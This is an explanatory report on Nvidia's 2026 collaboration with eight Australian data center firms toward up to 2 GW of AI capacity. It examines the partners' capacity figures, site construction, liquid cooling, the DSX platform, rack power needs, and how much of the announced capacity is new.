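# Nvidia's 2026 partnership with Australian data center companies to expand AI computing capacity

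## What Nvidia announced and who takes part

On 9 September 2026 (10 September in Australia), Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence, announced that it is working with eight companies to expand AI computing in Australia. They are Firmus, Sharon AI, IREN, Megaport, ResetData, CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk. The group consists of data center owners, companies that rent out computing power, and a network operator. In its press release, Nvidia (2026) put the target at "up to a 2-gigawatt buildout by 2027". The data centers now operating in Australia have a combined capacity of about 1.6 gigawatts.

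The partners will operate "AI factories", Nvidia's term for data centers dedicated to AI computing. Nvidia will supply the chips and DSX, its platform for such sites, which includes facility designs, computing, networking and software. It will also provide "ecosystem support", which it did not define. Nvidia did not say in the release that it would own or run any of the sites.

The 2-gigawatt target covers "land, power and shell capacity", meaning a site, its electricity connection and a building with power and cooling systems, before any computers go in. Nvidia described this capacity as "designed to host" several generations of its hardware. Read literally, the target includes finished but empty halls. Reuters' *Nvidia teams up with Australian partners to build AI factory capacity* (2026) also uses cautious wording, describing projects that "could support" up to 2 gigawatts. The deadline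 is imprecise too, since "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

### Data centers, chips and gigawatts

A data center is a facility that houses computers for storing, moving and processing data, roughly as the Australian Bureau of Statistics defines it in *Spotlight* (2026). The most important and most expensive computers in an AI data center contain graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, and an AI model consists mostly of such calculations.

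GPUs do two kinds of work for AI: training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until its output is good enough to use. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Companies can build data centers for training far from any city, because no user is waiting on a training run. Inference for live users works better close to them, because the data has less distance to travel.

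The industry measures the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) of electric power, not by floor area or number of machines. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for the US Congress, calculates that a data center drawing 100 MW for 24 hours uses 2,400 megawatt-hours of energy. It also says analysts call a data center "hyperscale" above 100 MW. The glossary in AirTrunk's *Empowering Australias Digital Future* (2024) puts the threshold at 50 MW, so the term needs a figure in megawatts to be clear.

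By either standard, most Australian data centers are small. Only four of the 163 exceed 100 MW, according to Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026), and the average is about 10 MW. Two gigawatts would be equivalent to twenty sites of 100 MW each.

Most of the partners use one of two business models. In colocation, a company builds and runs a data center, then leases space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Colocation is common in Australia, where the tenants are increasingly large cloud and AI firms, according to the Climate Council's *Seizing the opportunity to do data centres right*. In the other model, an AI cloud company, or neocloud, owns or leases GPUs and rents out their computing time. Nvidia runs a program for neoclouds and calls its members Nvidia Cloud Partners. Under a June 2026 deal, for example, the neocloud Firmus buys Nvidia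 hardware and sells cloud services that run on it, and Nvidia earns a share of the cloud revenue on top of the hardware price, according to The News International's *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (2026). The GPUs in that deal are going to Batam in Indonesia, so they add nothing to the Australian total.

### The eight partners

Nvidia described the eight companies as a mix of Nvidia Cloud Partners and "AI infrastructure partners" but did not say which were which. The grouping below is based on each company's role as described in the release.

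| Role | Company | Its part, as Nvidia and the company describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | CDC | Runs more than 550 MW across Australia and New Zealand, with 800 MW under construction |
| Site owner | NEXTDC | Builds and runs liquid-cooled data centers, including AI factories on DSX |
| Site owner | AirTrunk | Is adding powered buildings with liquid cooling across the region |
| AI cloud company | Firmus | Is expanding Project Southgate, a group of AI factories for customers in Australia and Asia-Pacific |
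| AI cloud company | Sharon AI | Is deploying up to 68,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| AI cloud company | IREN | Is developing an 800 MW campus at Bundey, South Australia |
| AI cloud company | ResetData | Rents computing to businesses, government and researchers who need their data to stay in Australia |
| Network company | Megaport | Rents out computing, mainly for inference, through its subsidiary Latitude.sh |

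The roles partly overlap. IREN owns land, power connections and buildings as well as GPUs, and its co-chief executive Daniel Roberts calls the company "vertically integrated". Firmus develops its own AI factories. A pure site owner such as CDC may never own a GPU. The line about the partners operating the AI factories therefore covers two jobs, since in a colocation hall the owner keeps the power and cooling running while the tenant runs the computers.

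Adding up the partners' announced capacity could give a total well above what they build, because the list includes both site owners and possible tenants. If an AI cloud company fills 50 MW of space in a colocation owner's building, both companies can truthfully report the same 50 MW of AI capacity.

### Two gigawatts beside Australia's 1.6

Most readers saw the 1.6 GW baseline in a Reuters story of 10 September, which the American news site KSL carried as *Nvidia plans major expansion of data centre capacity in Australia*. Reuters took the number from Data Centres Australia, the industry's lobby group, which relies on the market research firm DC Byte. It is the best count available, and it has risen slowly. In April, DC Byte (2026) put operating capacity at 1.4 GW for the end of 2025, and *Australia data centre forecast flags phantom demand* (Tarre, 2026) gave 1.5 GW as the current figure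 from the same forecast report. The second edition, with data to 30 September, gives 1.6 GW. *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026) reports this as a gain of 0.1 GW in six months, and at that pace another 2 GW would take ten years.

Reuters also wrote that the plan would more than double the nation's "current load", which confuses load with capacity. The 1.6 GW is IT capacity, the power that the data centers can deliver to their computers, excluding cooling and other building systems. Load is the power that the data centers actually draw, and it is much lower.

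The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power system in the east and south-east of the country, measures the load. In AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026) the average demand of data centers on that grid stands at just over 700 MW in mid-2026, up from nearly 200 MW in January 2018. Over the year to June 2026 they used about 5 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 3% of the total on that grid. (A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.)

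Adding 2 GW to the current 1.6 GW of capacity would bring the total to 3.6 GW, a little more than double, which is presumably the calculation Reuters used. If the 2 GW were continuous load, it would raise the current load from 0.7 GW to 2.7 GW, nearly four times today's level. Running at full power for a year, 2 GW would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours, more than three times what all the data centers on the eastern grid use now.

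That second outcome is unlikely any time soon, because data centers do not draw their full capacity. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025), commissioned by Amazon's cloud business, explains why. Operators need room for peaks in demand of 25% to 33%, depending on the type of data center. They install spare equipment so that a failure does not interrupt service, and they usually ask the grid for a margin on top. New sites also take years to fill, on average about nine for colocation and fifteen for the largest cloud companies. Oxford Economics expected the likely projects to draw 48% of their requested capacity once mature. AEMO estimates around 50% for mature sites, according to iTnews' *AEMO predicts seven-fold rise in data centre power use over next decade*. The actual average in the year to June 2026 was about 27%, because many sites are still filling up.

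Those percentages are shares of the grid connection, which is larger than the IT capacity, so the 27% can't be applied to the 1.6 GW. Dividing 0.7 GW by 1.6 GW gives about 44%, but this is rough because the 0.7 GW includes cooling and excludes Western Australia and the Northern Territory, while the 1.6 GW excludes cooling and covers the whole country. The ratios also come from data centers that were mostly built before the AI boom. AI factories may well fill faster, because a company that has just bought tens of thousands of GPUs has a strong incentive to use them from the first month.

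Whichever quantity one uses, "double" is also correct only if the whole 2 GW is additional to existing capacity, and Nvidia did not say that it is.

### Existing projects under one target

Much of the 2 GW was in progress before September. Nvidia wrote that the eight partners "are already investing" in AI factories on its platform, and CDC's 550 MW were in operation on the day of the announcement, though the company did not say how much of that houses AI hardware. An earlier Nvidia post about its AI cloud partners worldwide described Project Southgate, with sites in Tasmania, Melbourne, South Australia and New South Wales, and listed IREN and Sharon AI among the companies building with its technology. IREN's global arrangement with Nvidia covers up to 5 GW and is centered on a 2 GW campus in Texas, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure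 buildout*.

The technology news site The Next Web concluded in *Nvidia signs eight Australian data centre partners* that the construction is not new, but that Nvidia now presents it as a single program with a gigawatt target. Adding the 2 GW to what the partners had already announced would therefore double-count some of the 2 GW, and perhaps most of it.

The word "signs" in that headline is stronger than the wording of the release. Nvidia wrote that it "is collaborating" with the eight partners and described no joint contract. It has separate agreements, some of them large, with individual partners, each with its own terms.

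### What Nvidia left out

The Next Web reported that the announcement lacked a timetable for each site, a capital commitment, a customer, and any mention of power generation. Two of these claims match the release, and the other two need correcting.

Nvidia and its partners have not given a timetable or an overall sum of money. Bundey is the only individual site named, and it has no date. ChannelNews' *Nvidia Backs Massive 2GW Australian AI Data Centre Buildout* also reports these omissions, and adds that the companies had not said how much of the capacity would be operating by the end of 2027.

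The release includes comments from the chief technology officer of Heidi, a healthcare startup that makes AI software for clinicians, and from the head of AI engineering for Rovo at Atlassian, the Australian software company. Marcel Zalloua of ResetData also mentions ProCan, a cancer research team at the Children's Medical Research Institute, as a user of high-performance computing. The Next Web overlooked Atlassian when it wrote that a healthcare startup was the only customer-side voice, but its underlying complaint still holds. Heidi and Atlassian talk mostly about building products with Nvidia's models and hardware. Neither commits to renting any of the 2 GW, and the release doesn't identify who will pay for the new capacity.

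Nvidia wrote in the release that expanding capacity would help in "supporting additional power generation projects", and CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, said that CDC's facilities use 100% renewable electricity. The Next Web was therefore wrong to say that the announcement did not contain "a word about generation", but it was right in substance, because Nvidia identified no power station, supplier or quantity of electricity for the 2 GW.

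Nvidia did not break down the 2 GW, which may be the most awkward omission and is missing from The Next Web's list. It did not say how much each partner contributes, whether capacity already in operation counts, or whether the figure covers the computers alone or the whole site. The partners' own numbers don't provide this breakdown. Sharon AI counts in GPUs, and IREN gives the size of an entire campus with no completion date. CDC combines Australia and New Zealand, and its 800 MW under construction is twice the 0.4 GW that Sean, relaying the industry's October count, reports for all of Australia. New Zealand might account for some of that difference, but more likely CDC and DC Byte define "under construction" differently.

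## Land, power and shell: how CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk prepare sites

CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk supply the sites, electricity connections and buildings for the plan. Nvidia's 2 GW figure applies to this part of it. The companies' work starts years before a tenant installs GPUs, and each company counts its megawatts at different stages of that work. Capacity listed as "under construction" can be anything from a concrete slab to a nearly finished hall.

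### From an empty plot to a finished hall

The owner first buys industrial land, preferably close to a high-voltage line. It pays with its own equity and debt because it usually has no tenant yet. It then applies to the state or local council for development approval. Assessors look at noise, fumes from the backup generators, traffic and building height, which often takes about a year for a large site. Objections from neighbors and requests for further studies can prolong the process. A lot of announced capacity is still at this stage. NEXTDC's *FY26 Results Presentation* (2026) lists the company's two largest sites, M5 in Melbourne (1.2 GW) and S7 in Sydney (550 MW), under "Design & Town Planning". Together they make up more than half of NEXTDC's 3 GW of planned capacity.

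The grid connection is harder for the owner to control. The owner asks the network company for a maximum amount of power, the network company studies whether its lines and transformers can carry it, and the two sign a connection agreement. The owner pays for the studies and for equipment that serves only its site. If the network company has to build new lines or substations first, the wait can be several years. A rule change partway through can also disrupt a project. Transgrid, which runs the high-voltage network in New South Wales, has a new policy for allocating capacity, and NEXTDC obtained written confirmation that the policy does not apply to S4, its largest site under construction. NEXTDC also says that power arrangements "are in place" for all its contracted capacity but "continue to progress through defined stages", so some of that capacity may not be connected yet.

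Power reaches a large campus at a voltage far too high for computers, and a substation steps it down. CDC invests in substations for its large campuses, according to the August edition of Infratil's *Investor newsletter* (2026). Infratil, a New Zealand investment company, owns almost half of CDC and publishes most of CDC's figures. During a power cut, batteries run the computers until diesel generators start. Manufacturers build large transformers and generators to order, and delivery can take longer than putting up the walls, so owners often have to order them before they have a tenant.

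Construction is comparatively quick. CDC started work on its Laverton campus in Melbourne in February 2025, according to Infratil's *CDC hosts Melbourne data centre site visit*. Infratil's *Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026* show that the first building began operating 20 months later, in October 2026. The rest of the campus is still to come. However, JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) found that over half of data center projects worldwide faced delays in 2025, and the property firm advised tenants to allow for late equipment and rising costs. Australian projects may do better or worse than the global figure.

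Customers can sign a lease at any stage, and the largest now sign before the data center is built. In May 2026, CDC signed a 555 MW contract for capacity on campuses it was still developing. The 30-year term includes renewal options of up to 20 years, so the customer may be bound for only ten. Signing early helps the owner because lenders prefer a project with a committed tenant.

Before handover, engineers plug large heaters into the hall in place of computers, cut the grid supply and check that the batteries, generators and cooling can handle the load. The tenant then moves in, usually in stages. NEXTDC's contracts include delayed start dates and gradual increases, and the company counts contracted capacity separately from capacity that already earns revenue.

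### How liquid cooling works

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a GPU comes out as heat. In an ordinary data center, fans blow cold air through the servers to remove it. Direct-to-chip cooling replaces most of that air with liquid, in a chain of steps:

1. A metal plate with fine channels inside, called a cold plate, sits directly on the chip. Pumps push coolant, usually water mixed with glycol, through the channels, where it picks up heat.
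2. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, in or near the row of racks. There it passes its heat through thin metal walls to a separate loop of water belonging to the building, then returns to the chips. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the fine channels.
3. The building's water flows to coolers on the roof or beside the hall. Fans blow outside air across the pipes and carry the heat away.

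Liquid cools better than air because a liter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature. Infratil's *CDC investor presentation and guidance update* (2026) puts the bottom of the range for Nvidia's Blackwell generation at 130 kilowatts per rack. If the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes through the rack, removing that heat takes about 3 liters of water or almost 11 cubic meters of air a second.

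Warmer coolant also leaves more electricity for the computers. In an example CDC calls illustrative, a site has 130 MW of power in total. With coolant at 25°C, the site can run 100 MW of computers and needs the other 30 MW for cooling and other building systems. At 45°C, those systems need only 11 MW, which leaves 119 MW for computers. The main reason is that water at 45°C is hotter than the outside air on almost any Australian day, so fans can cool it without refrigeration machines. The gain depends on customers agreeing to run their hardware that warm.

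A hall designed for air-cooled servers has cold-air ducts and fans but no coolant pipes to the racks. To install Nvidia's current systems, the owner has to add those pipes, coolant distribution units, leak detection and heavier power cables. The floor may also need strengthening, since a full rack weighs well over a tonne. If other customers are still using the hall, the crew has to work around running computers. Some air cooling has to stay because cold plates don't cover every part of a Blackwell rack. CDC describes the later Vera Rubin generation as 100% liquid-cooled.

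CDC has an advantage here because it has been building its facilities with closed-loop liquid cooling for more than 18 years. It says it can deploy fully liquid-cooled hardware quickly at all of them. It still has to connect each building's loop to the racks.

### What a tenant gets in a powered shell

"Powered shell" has no fixed meaning. In the narrow sense, it is a weatherproof building with a grid connection and fiber lines, and the tenant installs everything inside, including backup power and cooling. AirTrunk's "AI-ready powered shells", as described in Nvidia's September release, also include direct-to-chip cooling infrastructure. Nvidia's phrase "land, power and shell" could fit either meaning, though the description of the capacity as "designed to host" Nvidia hardware suggests the broader one.

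NEXTDC's "built capacity" falls somewhere in between. It is the designed power capacity of halls that NEXTDC has fitted out, but it is not always ready for GPUs because the company may still need to add backup generators, cooling equipment or racks to suit a customer. The customer can end up paying for this last stage. NEXTDC's spending plan for the year to June 2027 includes up to A$500 million of fit-out that customers will reimburse.

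Even in a fully equipped hall, the tenant must supply the racks of GPUs, the storage, the network switches and the cables that join thousands of chips into one machine. The tenant then connects this equipment to the power and coolant supplies and tests for faulty parts before renting out any computing. The hardware usually costs more than the building, which is itself expensive. AirTrunk plans to invest more than A$5 billion in MEL2, a 354 MW campus in Melbourne, or about A$14 million per megawatt.

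### Capacity at the three site owners

The table gives the latest capacity figures. The "Contracted" column includes both space in use and space the owner has yet to deliver, so it overlaps with the other two columns.

| Owner | Operating | Under construction | Contracted | Area and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 550 MW | 810 MW | 1.1 GW | Australia and New Zealand, June to September 2026 |
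| NEXTDC | 278 MW | 522 MW | 730 MW | Australia only, June 2026 |
| AirTrunk | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given | Over 1.2 GW in total on five Australian campuses |

### CDC

The 550 MW is "leasable" capacity, which Infratil defines as capacity that CDC can contract out or already earns revenue from. CDC's earlier figures covered everything it had built. Infratil announced the change in July in its *CDC Independent Valuation* (2026). CDC had 568 MW at the end of 2025 on the old basis and 460 MW three months later on the new one, so comparing the two figures would make it look as if CDC had shrunk.

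Infratil does not split these totals between Australia and New Zealand. CDC's March map shows 26 buildings in Australia and four in Auckland, counting finished, unfinished and planned ones, so New Zealand's share is probably small, although buildings differ in size.

The amount under construction rose from 400 MW to 810 MW between March and June 2026. In that quarter CDC signed the 555 MW contract with an unnamed American customer. Infratil's *CDC signs 555MW data centre contract with US customer* (2026) calls it the largest data center contract in Australia's history, equal to about 40% of the capacity operating in the country in 2025. CDC will deliver it between April 2027 and March 2029, its 2028 and 2029 financial years. It should deliver another 70 MW of contracts sooner, from early 2027 into the months after March, according to Infratil's *Data centre demand drives growth and guidance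 increase*.

Customers had taken up 350 MW of CDC's 1.1 GW of contracted capacity by September, which leaves about 750 MW for CDC to deliver. Its main Australian campuses are in Canberra (where CDC started), at Eastern Creek and Marsden Park in Sydney, and at Brooklyn and Laverton in Melbourne. CDC is also building its first campus in Perth. It had finished one of six planned buildings at Marsden Park by March.

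CDC's owners are mostly long-term investors with links to government or pension savings. Infratil holds 49.7%, the Future Fund (Australia's sovereign wealth fund) holds 34.5%, and the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation (which manages federal employees' pensions) holds 12%. CDC's managers own the rest. In February 2026 the shareholders put in A$500 million to speed up construction, but most of the money now comes from debt. CDC expects to spend A$3.8 billion to A$4.2 billion in the year to March 2027, excluding land purchases. Since May it has sold A$700 million of ordinary bonds and A$1 billion of hybrid bonds, which mix features of debt and shares. In August it was also seeking US$400 million from American private investors.

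CDC's net debt reached A$5.98 billion in June, according to Motley Fool Australia's *Infratil shares on watch after CDC Data Centres' valuation climbs* (2026). That is about eight times the operating earnings CDC forecasts for this financial year. Much of the debt pays for buildings that do not earn rent yet, so the ratio is less alarming than it would be for a finished business. Moody's rates CDC Baa2, which is investment grade. Infratil expects CDC to earn A$2.2 billion a year once all the contracted capacity is in use, so the debt looks manageable if CDC finishes on schedule and the customers stay.

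### NEXTDC

NEXTDC is the easiest of the three to examine, because it is a listed company and reports every site. It had 288 MW built at the end of June 2026, 10 MW of it in Malaysia. It had added 80 MW in a year and has another 537 MW "in progress", of which 522 MW is in Australia. Three sites account for most of the Australian work:

| Site | Built | In progress | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|
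| S4, Sydney | None | 250 MW | 365 MW |
| M3, Melbourne | 60 MW | 165 MW | 225 MW |
| M2, Melbourne | 60 MW | 60 MW | 120 MW |

NEXTDC defines "in progress" as capacity where mechanical and electrical fit-out is under way, but the same presentation describes construction at S4 as "on track with first slab on ground", which is too early for fit-out. Without S4, the Australian total falls to 272 MW. NEXTDC's 522 MW and CDC's 810 MW each exceed the industry's count of 0.4 GW for all of Australia. Judging by S4, companies appear to classify capacity as under construction much earlier than the industry's analysts do, which may explain the difference.

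NEXTDC's customers have contracted 740 MW, up from 245 MW a year earlier and more than two and a half times what the company has built. NEXTDC (2026) announced about 250 MW of the increase in April, and NEXTDC's *Contracted Utilisation Update* (2026) reported another 73 MW in July. The company earned revenue on only 175 MW in June. It expects to start charging for another 197 MW by June 2027, a further 221 MW by June 2028, and the rest by mid-2030. It says binding contracts cover all the capacity still to come, but warns that some of it may be completed late or not at all.

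NEXTDC can't pay for this growth from its own income. It spent A$3.4 billion on construction and land in the year to June, while its operations brought in about A$100 million of cash. This year it plans to spend A$5.25 billion to A$5.75 billion. It arranged A$9.75 billion of new funding: A$5.8 billion of bank debt, A$1.5 billion of new shares, and the rest in hybrids and notes that rank behind the bank debt. Cash and unused credit came to A$8.7 billion, enough for about a year and a half at the planned rate. NEXTDC is also considering outside partners for S4, S7 and M5, which would give it more money but leave it with a smaller share of its largest sites.

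### AirTrunk

AirTrunk, which is privately owned, publishes much less. The American investment firm Blackstone and the Canada Pension Plan's investment board agreed in 2024 to buy it in a deal that valued it at over A$24 billion. The company said at the time that customers across Asia-Pacific had committed to more than 800 MW, but it did not give Australia's share.

When AirTrunk announced MEL2, it wrote that its Australian platform "now delivers over 1.2 GW across five campuses". That total included at least 354 MW at MEL2 that did not yet exist, since AirTrunk had only just acquired the site. w.media's *AirTrunk to add 345 MW facility in AUD 5bn Melbourne investment* lists the other four campuses as SYD1 (121 MW), SYD2 (158 MW) and SYD3 (330 MW) in Sydney, and MEL1 (276 MW) in Melbourne.

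SYD3 has since grown, and *Blackstone's AirTrunk seeks $3bn loan for one Sydney data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) put it at more than 400 MW in June. *AirTrunk taps green loan for Sydney data centre campus buildout* (Tjaardstra, 2026) reported that AirTrunk had secured A$4.25 billion for the project from 32 lenders by October and that the campus should be ready in mid-2028. Parts of it could open sooner. Excluding SYD3 and MEL2, AirTrunk's campuses have a combined planned capacity of 555 MW, but the company does not say how much of that is operating.

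### Space for Nvidia systems and for ordinary cloud customers

None of the three companies says how much of its capacity is for Nvidia hardware. NEXTDC reports "Cloud & AI" as a single category, which accounts for about 95% of its contracted megawatts. In 2025, Infratil similarly described "hyperscale and AI customers" as CDC's largest segment. These categories can include both a cloud company storing office files and an AI cloud company running thousands of GPUs.

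The companies' technical labels give little indication of how much capacity will house Nvidia or other AI systems. CDC's sites have Nvidia's DGX-Ready certification, which shows only that they can house Nvidia systems. NEXTDC says it operates AI factories built on DSX but does not give their size. Its project list marks just 6 MW of current construction (2 MW in Adelaide and 4 MW in Perth) as supporting an "AI deployment". The 60 MW under way at M2 will have liquid-to-chip cooling, which suggests AI hardware but doesn't identify the maker. Far more than 66 MW will probably go to AI, but NEXTDC's figures don't show how much.

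Firmus, which rents space from CDC, is the clearest example of an Nvidia-based tenant. Infratil's *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* described AI cloud companies as an "emerging customer segment". The segment is probably still small, because more than 90% of CDC's revenue comes from customers with investment-grade credit, which young AI cloud companies rarely have on their own.

Most of the space under construction seems to be for a few very large customers. NEXTDC has leased, or expects to lease, all or nearly all of S4 and M3 to one customer each. Those two sites make up 80% of its Australian construction. At CDC, the American customer's 555 MW would fill about two-thirds of the 810 MW under construction, if that count includes all of it. The companies have not named these customers. If they are large cloud companies, they may install Nvidia GPUs, but Amazon and Google also use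 AI chips of their own design. Neither CDC nor NEXTDC has disclosed what hardware these customers will buy, so the companies' figures don't show how much of this space, nearly 1 GW in total, will hold Nvidia systems.

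## The DSX platform: what Nvidia supplies

An operator that fills a hall with Nvidia hardware can use DSX for everything from the substation down to the power setting of each chip. Nvidia lists six parts of the platform, all of them designs or software:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| DSX Reference Design | Sets out the building, power, cooling, racks and networks, with a separate version for each hardware generation |
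| DSX Sim | Simulates a site and its networks, before construction and during operation |
| DSX MaxLPS | Fits more GPUs into a fixed power supply |
| DSX Flex | Adjusts computing work when the grid operator asks for lower demand or the power price changes |
| DSX Exchange | Carries data between the building's control systems and the computers |
| DSX OS | Sets up servers, schedules jobs and watches for faulty GPUs |

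The GPUs, racks and network equipment are separate purchases.

### The reference building

Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* includes an example site of about 250 MW. The site covers 157 acres (64 hectares) and has 110,592 GPUs in 1,536 racks across four halls. Power arrives at more than 100,000 volts and travels around the site at 34,500 volts. Fiber links join the halls into one cluster. No link can be longer than 500 meters, so the main switches sit in the middle of the building, and builders of larger sites can arrange the halls in an H shape.

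The design differs most from an ordinary colocation hall in its backup power. Battery-backed supplies cover the central network equipment and its cooling, but not the GPUs. Site-wide batteries are optional. Without them, a power cut would stop the GPUs, and a training run would have to restart from its last saved copy. An owner that accepts this risk saves a lot of money on batteries and generators.

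Operators can pick the parts of DSX they want. Nvidia writes that the platform "does not require a fully NVIDIA-supplied facility", and most of the building equipment comes from other companies. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support* lists Eaton, Schneider Electric, Siemens, Trane and Vertiv among the contributors. Siemens has also worked on its own detailed version with Nvidia and the suppliers nVent and Fluence. Firmus developed its liquid-cooled HyperCube design in Australia and aligned it with DSX.

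Much of the DSX software is open source, according to Nvidia's documentation, so an operator can change it or use something else. The full reference designs are available only to members of Nvidia's partner network.

Operators have much less choice over the computers. Every GB300 system needs Nvidia's GPUs, its Grace processors, and the switches and cables that join the GPUs inside the rack. Other companies can assemble the rack and supply its frame, power units, drives and cooling parts. Nvidia says more than 50 companies are preparing products for its current rack design, so an operator can get competing quotes for the rack but not for the chips in it.

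### One GB300 rack in the hall

A GB300 rack is a cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Lenovo, which sells its own version, gives a design power of 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. The design power works out to about 1.9 kW per GPU, including its share of the rack's other equipment.

Alternating current enters the rack through six or eight power shelves, which convert it to direct current at about 50 volts. A metal bar at the back of the rack distributes the current to the trays of chips. During training, thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, so the power they draw rises and falls sharply. To smooth out these changes, Nvidia added 65 joules of energy storage per GPU to the rack's power supplies. At 1.9 kW per GPU, that lasts about a thirtieth of a second, which is too short to keep the rack running through a power cut.

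On Lenovo's figures, the liquid loop removes 118 kW of the rack's heat and air removes the other 18 kW.

Nvidia's NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs in a rack work as one large computer, but they don't extend to other racks. Each GPU connects to other racks through its own network port, which runs at 800 gigabits per second, according to Nvidia's specification.

Those ports can connect to either of the two networks that the September release mentions for Sharon AI. Quantum InfiniBand is built for supercomputers, and nearly all InfiniBand equipment comes from Nvidia. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard used in almost every office and data center. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture* (Newsom, 2026) summarizes Nvidia's cluster design for the earlier GB200 rack, in which InfiniBand carries traffic between GPUs in different racks and Ethernet handles storage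 and management. Spectrum-X can also link the GPUs. An operator that chooses Ethernet can more easily change suppliers later, because several other companies make Ethernet switches.

### Software that moves power between racks

MaxLPS stands for "Maximum Land Power Shell", nearly the same words as in the 2 GW target. It addresses the problem that much of a data center's power doesn't go to useful AI work. In a 100 MW example from Nvidia, only 60 MW does. Cooling and other building systems take 20 MW, losses in the racks take 10 MW, and the other 10 MW is wasted when jobs fail, restart or save their progress.

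More power sits idle because engineers reserve enough for every rack to run at its maximum at once, which rarely happens. Every few seconds, Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software measures how much power each GPU and rack is drawing, finds unused reserved power, and raises or lowers each GPU's power limit. If total draw stays below the site's limit, the operator can install extra racks on the same grid connection.

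Nvidia advertises "up to 40% more GPUs" from MaxLPS, a projection for Vera Rubin, the generation after GB300. In Nvidia's tests, the software cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW, and for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 kW to 101 kW, without slowing the work. A site could therefore fit 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks on the same power. Both tests used inference. Training keeps GPUs closer to full power and leaves less spare power to share, so a site with mostly training customers should expect a smaller gain. The software was still a developer preview when Nvidia published these results.

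### Fitting the next generation into the same building

The September release describes sites that can host "multiple generations" of Nvidia hardware. Vera Rubin, which is already on sale, is the obvious test of that claim. Nvidia is shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24. Most of the Australian orders announced so far are for the older GB300.

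A Vera Rubin rack also holds 72 GPUs, but Nvidia puts its design power at 227 kW on the highest setting, 68% more than a GB300 rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same figure. At full design power, a hall with 10 MW for its racks can run 74 GB300 racks or 44 Vera Rubin racks. Upgrading to Vera Rubin would leave the hall with fewer GPUs and some empty floor, and each rack would give off much more heat.

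The cost of the upgrade depends on what the owner installed at the start. Nvidia advises builders to size the power cables and coolant pipes near each rack for the highest setting, and the building's main water loop for a lower, more efficient one. It also recommends leaving enough network capacity and rack positions for the largest number of GPUs the site might hold. Pipe size matters because a Vera Rubin rack needs much more coolant than a GB300 rack. At the design's minimum flow of 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, a GB300 rack needs about 180 liters a minute through its liquid loop, and a fully liquid-cooled Vera Rubin rack needs about 340.

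The owner pays for this extra capacity years before anyone uses it. If the owner skips it, Vera Rubin will need heavier cables, bigger pipes and probably more coolant distribution units. The racks, and usually the network equipment, need replacing either way.

The reference design lists even higher limits per cabinet, 198 kW for the older rack type and 330 kW for Vera Rubin. The 198 kW figure equals the combined rating of the six 33 kW power shelves in Lenovo's GB300 rack, so these limits probably describe what the power supplies can deliver. The racks should normally draw much less.

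Kyber, the rack Nvidia plans for its Rubin Ultra chips, may exceed the reference design's 330 kW limit. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the rack would draw 600 kW and told customers to plan land and power two to three years ahead, Data Center Dynamics reported. The version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to have half as many GPUs, and Lockwood wrote that it was unclear whether the rack now draws 300 kW, which would fit within the limit.

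Nvidia also plans to switch to 800-volt direct current for Kyber, so that thinner cables can carry more power. Operators can install Vera Rubin in existing halls that use alternating current, according to StorageReview. To install Kyber in such a hall, the owner would have to add conversion equipment and new power lines to the racks. Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) described rumors that the Kyber racks would slip to 2028.

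"Multiple generations" therefore fairly describes the land, the grid connection and the outer building. It can also apply to the halls for GB300 and Vera Rubin, if the owner oversized them. But an Australian hall that opens in 2027 may be only a year old when Nvidia starts selling a rack that the hall can't support without major work.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Two announced projects give a first estimate of how many GPUs 2 GW could power. Sharon AI plans up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs on 72 MW of new capacity in Australia. Firmus plans up to 170,000 "AI accelerators" on its 360 MW campus in Batam, Indonesia (Firmus, 2026). The table adds three technical designs and applies each ratio of GPUs per megawatt to the full 2 GW.

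| Project or design | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU | GPUs in 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon AI, GB300 | 72 MW | 40,000 | 1.8 kW | 1.1 million |
| Lenovo's GB300 rack alone | 135 kW | 72 | 1.9 kW | 1.07 million |
| Firmus, Batam | 360 MW | 170,000 | 2.1 kW | 0.94 million |
| Nvidia's example site | 263 MW | 110,592 | 2.4 kW | 0.84 million |
| Supermicro's Vera Rubin unit | 5 MW | 1,152 | 4.3 kW | 0.46 million |

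Sharon AI's figure of 72 MW looks too low for 40,000 GPUs. They would need 556 racks, which at 135 kW each would draw 75 MW, before counting storage or the main network switches. Sharon AI may plan to run the racks below their design power, which is the purpose of MaxLPS, or to install fewer GPUs, since it wrote "up to" 40,000. Either way, the 72 MW almost certainly covers the computers and excludes cooling.

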